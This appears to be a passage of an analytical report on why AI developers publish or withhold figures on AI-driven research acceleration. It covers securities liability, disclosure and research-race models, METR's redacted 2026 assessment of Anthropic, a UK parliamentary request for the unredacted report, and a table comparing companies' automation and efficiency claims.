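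A false figure can do a company far more harm in a registration statement than in a blog post, where it may only cause some embarrassment, though regulators can act on that too. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC does not check the figures for investors, and the cover of the filing states that the regulator has not passed judgement on its accuracy.

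The size of the penalty matters because the gains from exaggeration can be large. Suppose a false figure raised Anthropic's share price by 1%. The company would gain about $0.8 billion. If outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering the truth, exaggeration would pay on average unless discovery cost the company more than about $8 billion:

0.1 × cost of discovery > $0.8 billion

Regulators' fines have been far smaller. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over "AI washing", or false or exaggerated claims about AI. Carrier Management (2024) reported that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", a phrase Fortune (2024) quoted from the firm's marketing. Both firms were small, and a large developer would face a bigger fine. Still, shareholder lawsuits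 are probably the stronger deterrent, since damages can grow with investors' losses.

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, involves figures closer to those that AI developers publish. According to State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability*, the authorities accused Saniger in April 2025 of inventing automation rates above 90%. The criminal charges, one of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carry up to 20 years in prison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the case a first real test for fraud in AI disclosure. Nate was a private company, so executives can face criminal charges for lying to investors even if their company is not publicly traded.

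Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames AI washing on competitive pressure to look technologically sophisticated. Chan and colleagues expect a lagging company to keep quiet, but under this pressure it might exaggerate instead. The prospect of a lawsuit makes exaggeration less attractive, so an honest leading company's figure becomes more believable.

But the law works best against claims that are plainly true or false, such as Delphia's claims about how it used AI. Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions is harder to test because, as Montoro points out, the filing does not define a contribution. It could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so a shareholder who wanted to prove the figure false would first have to establish which was meant. Anthropic also warned that it calculates several of its operating metrics from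 internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

The June essay, which was not part of a share offering, defined its figure more carefully. The figure counted the lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company could attribute to Claude, and a footnote described gaps in the attribution. Legal liability gives a company a reason not to lie, but it may also lead to vague definitions, which leave more room for a defence.

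### Policymakers and the public

In the essay, Favaro and Clark used internal figures as evidence that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and safety research can keep up. A pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic wrote that it expected to take part if other leading developers did so verifiably. It did not promise to stop alone, arguing that this would only change which company was in front.

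Figures on AI research automation and the speed of progress matter more to this audience than figures on the computation behind a benchmark score, because they help in estimating how much time governments have to adapt.

On a charitable reading, the company was giving a warning in good faith. It knew something about the speed of progress that the public did not, and it published the data with serious caveats. Favaro and Clark called the rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and expected that staff had overestimated how much the AI helped them. In one test, a Claude model judged whether Claude or a human researcher had suggested the better next research step. The best model won 64% of the time when the researcher had gone off course. An advertiser would probably have left out the footnote reporting that models won only about 20% of the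 time when the researcher's choice had been a strong one.

Sceptics see the figures as self-promotion. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and the essay came out three days later. A columnist in the Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* noted that the company was selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that the trend might need an emergency brake. It left open whether this was "principled transparency or strategic positioning". *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may also gain from being seen as "the only safe lab", especially among corporate customers.

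The timing is weak evidence that the figures were meant to impress investors, because Anthropic's share sale took more than five months from the draft to the pricing, and anything it published that summer or autumn would have looked well timed. Gestión's *Anthropic dice que su modelo Claude ayuda* (2026) reports that in September the company released new figures on Claude's part in building its next version, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. The release could have been part of either a sustained warning or a promotional campaign.

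The conditions on the pause support the sceptics more. Fortune (2026) stressed that Anthropic advocated a pause only if other leading developers agreed to the same terms. Anthropic gives up nothing until rivals agree and someone builds a system to check them, and the essay says that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. On the other hand, the company told investors much the same thing as it told the public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

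The caveats are weaker evidence of good faith than they first appear, because readers tend to repeat a figure without them, and a company can benefit from that even if it qualified the figure carefully. The viral post about engineers is an extreme case. Both readings could also be right, since Anthropic may sincerely fear fast progress and also gain from being the company that warns about it. A better test would be whether it keeps publishing the same measures after they become unflattering, since the low-scoring health plans often stopped publishing theirs.

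### One speed-up, opposite reactions

Every audience sees the same public figure, so a company can't show investors a rapid speed-up and hide it from regulators, and can only change the wording around it. According to Notimerica's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the updated filing of early November combined the figures on AI-written code with a warning that Anthropic might soon meet its own definition of dramatic, AI-driven acceleration. The company told investors that this could be a considerable safety risk. It added that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

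This warning does not settle the question of motive either. Companies have to describe serious risks in a registration statement, and doing so helps protect them if investors later complain that they weren't warned. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its original filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The June essay, by contrast, discussed at length how people might lose control of AI systems.

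The earlier numerical example can show how such a conflict affects disclosure. Keep its even spread of companies, its disclosure cost of 0.1 and its assumption about how outsiders judge silence, but let q be a company's level of AI research automation. Investors reward the company by q, and the threat of regulation costs it r × q. If regulation is a mild threat, with r = 0.4, each company keeps 0.6q, and the threshold t is:

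0.6t − 0.1 = 0.6 × t/2, which gives t ≈ 0.33

Companies above a third publish, compared with those above 0.2 when regulation is no threat. If regulation outweighs the reward from investors, with r = 1.5, a higher level of automation leaves the company worse off by 0.5q. The pattern then reverses:

−0.5t − 0.1 = −0.5 × (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 0.6

Now the companies below 0.6 publish to show that they are not alarming, and the most automated ones stay silent.

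Anthropic's decision to publish high figures suggests that it expected to gain more from them than it would lose through regulation, possibly because the rules it asked for would also bind its rivals. A pause that applied to every frontier developer would slow Anthropic's growth somewhat but could preserve its position, while under a rule for Anthropic alone it could lose the lead. This motive is inferred, and Anthropic said its aim was to give society more time. Another developer with the same level of automation might expect harsher treatment from regulators and withhold its figures.

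## Why do leaders also withhold their most informative figures?

In November 2026 Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but removed most of the evidence behind it. Competition explains this better than fear of regulators does, because some figures only show that a company is ahead, while others help rivals catch up. Fear of regulators would have been a reason to withhold the conclusion, since that was the alarming part.

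### How a number can help a rival

A capability index score, such as Claude Fable 5.2's 174, mostly shows a rival how far behind it is, not what to change in its own training. A breakdown of efficiency gains by training stage is more useful to the rival. If most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade, the rival can move chips and staff to that stage.

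Suppose a rival has ten ideas for improving its model, only one works, and each takes a month to test. If it tests them in random order, it finds the right one after 5.5 months on average. If the leader's figures narrow the choice to two, the average falls to 1.5 months. The rival saves four months without learning how the leader made the idea work.

A single result can also help rivals by showing that an approach is worth trying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It published charts in which o1's mathematics scores rose steadily with more computing, both in training and in answering. OpenAI left the amounts of computing off the charts, but rivals could still see that the approach kept working as its scale increased. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with comparable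 scores, though it might have developed the model as quickly without seeing the charts.

Finally, a figure can change how hard rivals compete. A company might be six months behind the leader, measured at the old rate of progress, and assume that both are still improving at that rate. If the leader is instead improving twice as fast, the gap will grow to 18 months within a year. A published figure that revealed this could lead the company to raise more money or cut its safety testing short before the gap widens.

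### Three models of research races

In *Innovation and Communication* (1983), the economists Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter consider a company that needs outside money to finish an invention. It can get better terms by showing investors how good its research is, but competitors see whatever it shows. A company with good research therefore discloses only part of what it knows. Investors infer the rest from how much it was willing to reveal to competitors, who can use only the part they saw.

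In a simplified example, a strong company will be worth 100 after raising 30, and a weak one will be worth 60 after raising the same amount. If investors take silence as a sign of weakness, a silent strong company must sell half its shares to raise the money, which leaves its owners with 50. If it instead publishes a result that the weak company can't match, and this helps rivals enough to lower its value by 5, it is worth 95 and sells about 32% of its shares, so its owners keep 65. Publishing is better for the owners as long as it lowers the company's value by less than 20. A second result would help rivals further without changing any investor's mind, so the company keeps it secret.

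David Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) adds a reason to publish that doesn't involve investors. Publishing an interim result helps a competitor, but it also signals that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the competitor to give up.

Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, and the rival must spend 30 to stay in. The rival thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, so it stays, but the leader has a strong interim result and the rival's true chance is only 20%. If the leader publishes the result, the rival learns enough from it to raise its chance to 25%. That is too low to justify spending 30, so the rival drops out and the leader wins. But if staying in costs only 20, the rival carries on, and the leader has reduced its chance of winning from 80% to 75%.

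Frontier AI is probably closer to the second case. The largest developers have already paid for much of their computing and expect an enormous prize, so they are unlikely to drop out because a competitor is ahead. A leader that published its figures would therefore help these rivals without deterring them, although it might discourage a start-up that was still deciding whether to train a frontier model.

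James Anton and Dennis Yao's *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004) explains why inventors protect large inventions mainly by keeping them secret when legal protection is weak. In their model, an inventor has found a cheaper way to make a product and chooses how much to reveal, when the law may or may not punish a competitor for copying it. Competitors leave small inventions alone because the expected damages outweigh the benefit. They copy medium-sized ones, and the damages they expect to pay work like a licence fee. For example, a competitor with a 50% chance of having to pay 20 would not copy an invention worth 8 to it, but would copy one worth 50.

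Legal protection for training methods is weak in practice because a patent holder can't see what a competitor runs in its data centre. By this reasoning, a leading developer should publish its minor techniques and hide its major ones, so its published research would be a poor guide to its best work.

These models are about discoveries, and a figure normally reveals much less than the discovery behind it. Publishing a figure should therefore harm a leader less than publishing the discovery would, but it still does some harm, which grows with the amount of detail.

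### The retreat from publication

AI companies used to publish much more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the computation needed to train it (about 3 × 10²³ operations). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave neither, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

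OpenAI did advertise its skill in the same report. It described how it had predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of the model's errors, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The chart set GPT-4's computation to 1, so readers could see how accurate the prediction was without learning how much computing OpenAI had used. This is close to the partial disclosure that Bhattacharya and Ritter describe.

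By 2024 many frontier developers had stopped disclosing how much computation they used in pre-training. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly imposed a six-month embargo on some papers. One of its researchers told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Google had published the transformer design in 2017, and its competitors built their own models on it.

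### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026, shows unusually clearly what a leader will and won't release, because the evaluators saw both. The team was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny puts its size at the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

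*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning and forecasts of a future model's metrics, as well as test scores and staffing data. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models itself.

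METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. Its estimates of the acceleration factor vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
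| Range that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies produce the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

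Progress at Anthropic had been rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. But scores for newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone who saw only released models could more easily have concluded that nothing had changed except for one unusually good release.

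METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add together, an acceleration factor of 2 means that each calendar year brings one extra year of progress at the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year. AI's contribution would be only 0.24 extra years if the true factor is 1.3, and 1.6 if it is 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors besides AI had mattered in late 2025.

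Staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

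METR also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

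METR's report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds to this list the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The table below compares these items with what METR published on the same questions.

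| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | A factor of about 2, with index scores | Key intermediate measures |
| Where does the improvement come from? | Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | The reasons for this judgement |
| What could stop further acceleration? | No obvious bottleneck over the next year, as Lorica reports | Details of possible bottlenecks |
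| How good will the next models be? | No forecasts | Forecasts of their performance |

The published findings mostly show that Anthropic is moving fast. Much of the withheld material would help a rival decide how to respond. For instance, a competitor could use an account of bottlenecks to decide whether to buy more chips for experiments or hire more researchers.

The redactions also count against Chan and colleagues' guess that leaders will advertise efficiency gains. Chan and colleagues rated the sensitivity of compute efficiency as low to moderate, and an estimate of algorithmic progress measures much the same thing. Yet Anthropic, which had the highest score on Epoch's index within days of METR's publication, treated these estimates as too sensitive to release. METR may have seen detailed estimates by technique or training stage, and Anthropic might have been willing to publish a single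 yearly percentage. But the episode suggests a leader's fear of helping rivals deserved more weight in the rating.

Earlier work by METR did not raise the problem to the same degree. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Both reports were about the danger that AI systems would misbehave. The later 2026 assessment was about how Anthropic was getting faster, and evidence about that is much more useful to competitors.

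### What outsiders can work out anyway

People drew conclusions from the headline figure even without the redacted details. Ajeya Cotra used the published factor of 2 to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Training compute did not grow faster, so efficiency advances, or compute multipliers, had to supply the whole increase. Let f be the share of earlier progress that came from them. To double the overall rate, they must grow faster by a factor of:

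(1 + f) ÷ f

This is 3 if they used to supply half of all progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and experimental computing matter equally and computing stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so finding multipliers two or three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in the Slack polls.

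A rival can do the same arithmetic and learn that heavy use of AI systems may be worth several times the existing workforce, even though it would not learn how Anthropic's researchers use theirs. That gives the rival a good reason to allocate more of its chips to AI agents. The simplest figure in the report, which AP (2026) relayed to a general audience on the day of publication, may therefore have sped up the race a little by itself.

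### The exchange with Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked the company either to hand it over by December 4 or to explain each redaction.

Anthropic did neither. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one explanation for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White therefore declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which White called a trade-off that the company continued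 to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee of Parliament. He also wrote that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

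Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. Rivals gain nothing from a document they never see, so White's reasons apply to a confidential copy only if the committee might leak it. Every additional reader does increase that risk, but White's letter did not mention it. Anthropic could also have offered to let a few members read the report at its offices.

### Secrecy for safety's sake

The safety argument for redaction is that disclosure can make the race closer, and a close race is dangerous. A company with a six-month lead can delay a model for six months of extra testing before a rival catches up. If its figures save the rival four months, as in the earlier example, it can delay for only two. More companies would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and gives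 compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The company's solution was to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

This argument depends on what the leader does with its lead. Secrecy gives it more time for safety work if it delays models to do that work, but mainly protects its market position if it uses every month to build the next model. White's letter says that Anthropic has begun voluntary steps towards principles that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The letter also puts commercial sensitivity before the risk of accelerating others. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart from the redactions, because publishing the same figure would usually both help rivals and hurt profits.

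Releasing the headline factor is slightly awkward for the safety argument. A company concerned only with slowing its rivals might have hidden that figure too, since rivals can use it to judge how fast they need to go. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the public needed to know the pace of development much more than the technical details. But it would then be accepting that some disclosures are worth making even if they speed up the race, and the dispute would be about which ones.

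Secrecy may also keep figures from the public more effectively than from rivals. Researchers talk to friends at other companies and take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but members of Parliament have no such sources. A redacted figure could therefore become common knowledge in the industry within months while the people meant to oversee the industry still can't see it.

In another essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader objection. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that someone could simply verify. An accountant's opinion can stand in for the accounts because accountants follow agreed rules, but METR has no comparable rules. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert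 who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion. Researchers who can't see the evidence can't check METR's conclusion or use the evidence to develop better methods.

METR had the right to say where redactions mattered, so Anthropic could not quietly remove evidence and leave the impression that METR had published everything important. Still, METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers may wonder whether an evaluator would object strongly to an unreasonable redaction.

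Others defend the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full version. Accepting them is reasonable in this case, because without the power to redact, Anthropic might have shown METR much less, and the public would then have had neither the evidence nor the estimate.

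Another decision is harder to defend as a way of slowing rivals. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and improving capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The percentage used for safety would not show anyone how to train a better model, but it could embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety research. But because the figure would do little to help rivals, there is more reason to worry that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny.

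The case for secrecy is strongest for recent, detailed information about what makes training more efficient, such as the gain from each technique. It is weaker for withholding totals or refusing to share figures confidentially with a legislature. It also weakens with time, because a figure is no longer useful to competitors once they have matched the result. Anthropic could publish its 2026 estimates of algorithmic progress a year or two later, when they would no longer help anyone catch up but would still let researchers check METR's judgement. If it still refused, protecting the public from a faster race would be a much less convincing reason.

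## Does the published record fit the pattern?

The figures published in 2025 and 2026 only partly fit the idea that leading companies publish and trailing companies withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest-scoring models, published the most detail about AI research automation. But trailing companies made several of the boldest numerical claims about compute efficiency, the measure Chan and colleagues had in mind.

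### Code written by AI

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged into production in May, up from low single digits before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. The company considered this conservative, partly because the remaining lines include automatically generated files. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Its October share filing gave a figure of over 90% for September, but this was a share of "contributions", which the filing did not define. The rise from over 80% to over 90% could therefore reflect more use of Claude, a different way of counting, or both.

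The essay's other headline figure has two baselines. The introduction gives an eightfold increase in the code that engineers ship per quarter, compared with 2021–2025. The main text gives the same increase in code per day for "the typical engineer", but compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the 2021–2025 average is higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 was twice the earlier level, the average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

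Google's figure covers the whole company, including engineers who work on products such as Search and Maps. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported 50%, and 75% by April 2026. Yet Google had already reported 50% on its research blog in June 2024. That figure was the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all the characters they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. If a file has 40 accepted characters, 40 typed and 80 pasted, AI's share is 50% by this method but only 25% of the whole file.

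Meta gave investors a much smaller number. In January 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Meta's engineers may have gained less from AI than Anthropic's, or Meta may have measured something closer to finished work than lines of code. Outsiders can't tell which without a definition of "output".

### How much of the research AI does

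Anthropic's September 2026 figure, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, covers more than code. The share had been below 1% in February. IT之家 reports that Anthropic took the rating scale from Epoch AI. In August, AI was at least a collaborator, the level below leading, in more than 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

The underlying change may have been more gradual than that rise makes it look. If a quarter of all tasks sat just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a small improvement in the model could move all of them across and raise the published share by 25 percentage points. News coverage, such as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), focused on the share above the line. Claude itself did the grading, but Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor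 such measures.

OpenAI had published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), eleven days earlier, on September 6. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August. With an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent running time, equivalent to one agent per researcher working around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time.

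The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, this comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the cost to the company may be lower. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

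These figures show how much AI the researchers use, which is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their research. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as much as one that finds a better training method. OpenAI gave no overall acceleration factor and expected progress to rise more slowly than these measures. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company noted that its computing capacity had also grown a lot.

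OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

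Anthropic did publish a staff estimate of how AI affected their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median answer was about four times as much output with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate how far AI had taken over each task, while OpenAI used Epoch's list of research activities to sort the text its agents produced. Comparing 26% with 3.1 therefore can't show which company has automated more of its research.

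### Google's finding of no significant acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work but that people remain involved.

"End-to-end" means the whole process, from choosing an idea to finishing a model. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding five times as fast. The coding now takes 4 days and the project takes 84, so the whole process is only about 1.2 times as fast. A company could automate most of its coding and still find little overall acceleration. "No significant acceleration" is also consistent with a small one.

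Google was only slightly behind its main rivals on Epoch's index at the time, and Mantell and Stewart wrote that it had not been this close to the frontier since February. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company was trying to regain ground after months of delays and a change of leadership at DeepMind.

Google was behind its rivals when it published a result that made its research look less automated than theirs. OpenAI had said a month earlier that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, and METR estimated soon afterward that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google's result is easy to find because it appears as a section heading in the report's table of contents.

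The finding may also have helped Google. A safety report has to persuade readers that a model is safe enough to release, and slow automation is reassuring. In the earlier example where the threat of regulation outweighed investors' enthusiasm, only the least automated companies published. The figure of 75% of new code, by contrast, was suited to customers and investors. Still, the finding could be correct, and Google's reason to welcome it doesn't make it less credible than a rival's boast. Google gave up the chance to claim in the same report that its research was speeding up like its rivals'.

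### Training cost and efficiency

The best-known disclosure of training costs came from DeepSeek, which had far less computing than the American leaders. In December 2024 it reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million:

2.664 million (pre-training) + 0.119 million (longer inputs) + 0.005 million (post-training) = 2.788 million hours

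DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. These omissions were large, since developers can spend more on experiments than on a final run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for work other than the final training of released models. Many people nevertheless took DeepSeek's figure as the full cost of building V3. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's progress.

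DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 drew a rare disclosure from a leading company. That month, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He estimated that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, if Sonnet cost $30 million, an equivalent model would cost about $9.4 million to $13.4 million seven to ten months later. V3 cost less than that, but Amodei judged it weaker than Sonnet, so he saw no sharp break with the trend. He disclosed only a rough range for an older model, and did so when it helped him argue that DeepSeek's achievement was less dramatic than it looked.

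In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its models for users. Chip rental would have cost $87,072, and charging the full price of its R1 model for all the text processed would have brought in $562,027, a profit of 545% of the cost. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because its V3 model was cheaper, its website and app were free, and it offered discounts at night. About 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the rental, but DeepSeek did not publish what it collected. The calculation excluded research and training.

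Other Chinese developers advertised efficiency that year. In February Moonshot AI reported that its version of the Muon training algorithm was about twice as efficient as AdamW, the usual choice. In September Alibaba said that a new Qwen model outperformed an older one that had cost more than ten times as much to train.

Two American companies published multiples of the kind that Chan and colleagues discuss. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. At its release, Grok 4 briefly ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general index. But a factor of six means little unless readers know which earlier system xAI used as the baseline and at what level of performance it made the comparison.

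Meta's figure had a clearer baseline. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first model after the poorly received Llama 4 series, and said it could now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. That comparison was with Meta's own earlier model, and Muse Spark still trailed the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also claimed an advantage over the other base models it could compare, but its main American rivals don't publish the training compute needed for a full comparison.

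The table sets out the main figures with each company's standing at the time.

| Date | Company and standing | Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek: strong among open-weight developers, behind OpenAI's best | $5.6 million to train V3 | Chip-hours of the official run at $2 each | Earlier research, experiments, staff |
| Mar 2025 | DeepSeek: close to the frontier | 545% theoretical profit | One day's possible revenue against chip rental | Actual revenue, research and training costs |
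| Jul 2025 | xAI: first on one general index | 6-fold training efficiency | Gain from infrastructure and algorithms | Baseline and performance level |
| Jan 2026 | Meta: behind | 30% more output per engineer | Change since the start of 2025 | Definition of output |
| Apr 2026 | Meta: behind, but recovering | Over 10-fold compute efficiency | Computation to match Llama 4 Maverick | Full comparison with leading rivals |
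| Apr 2026 | Google: near the frontier in February, then further behind | 75% of new code | AI-generated code approved by engineers | Separate figure for AI research |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic: among the leaders | Over 80% of merged code | Production lines traced to Claude | Effect on research speed |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI: among the leaders | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agent running time in the research organisation | Overall acceleration factor |
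| Sep 2026 | Anthropic: among the leaders | 26% of research work led by AI | Tasks rated by Claude | Independent ratings |
| Oct 2026 | Google: slightly behind | No significant acceleration | The whole research process | A matching test at its rivals |

### Do leaders disclose more?

The evidence on automation mostly supports this version of the claim. OpenAI thought it was in front when it published its account, which Fortune (2026) described as "unusually granular". In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published two days later, its finance chief called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model (Friar, 2026). Anthropic was in a similar position when it published its June essay. Its Mythos Preview had scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in April, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google's October report is an exception, because Google was behind when it published this assessment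 of automation.

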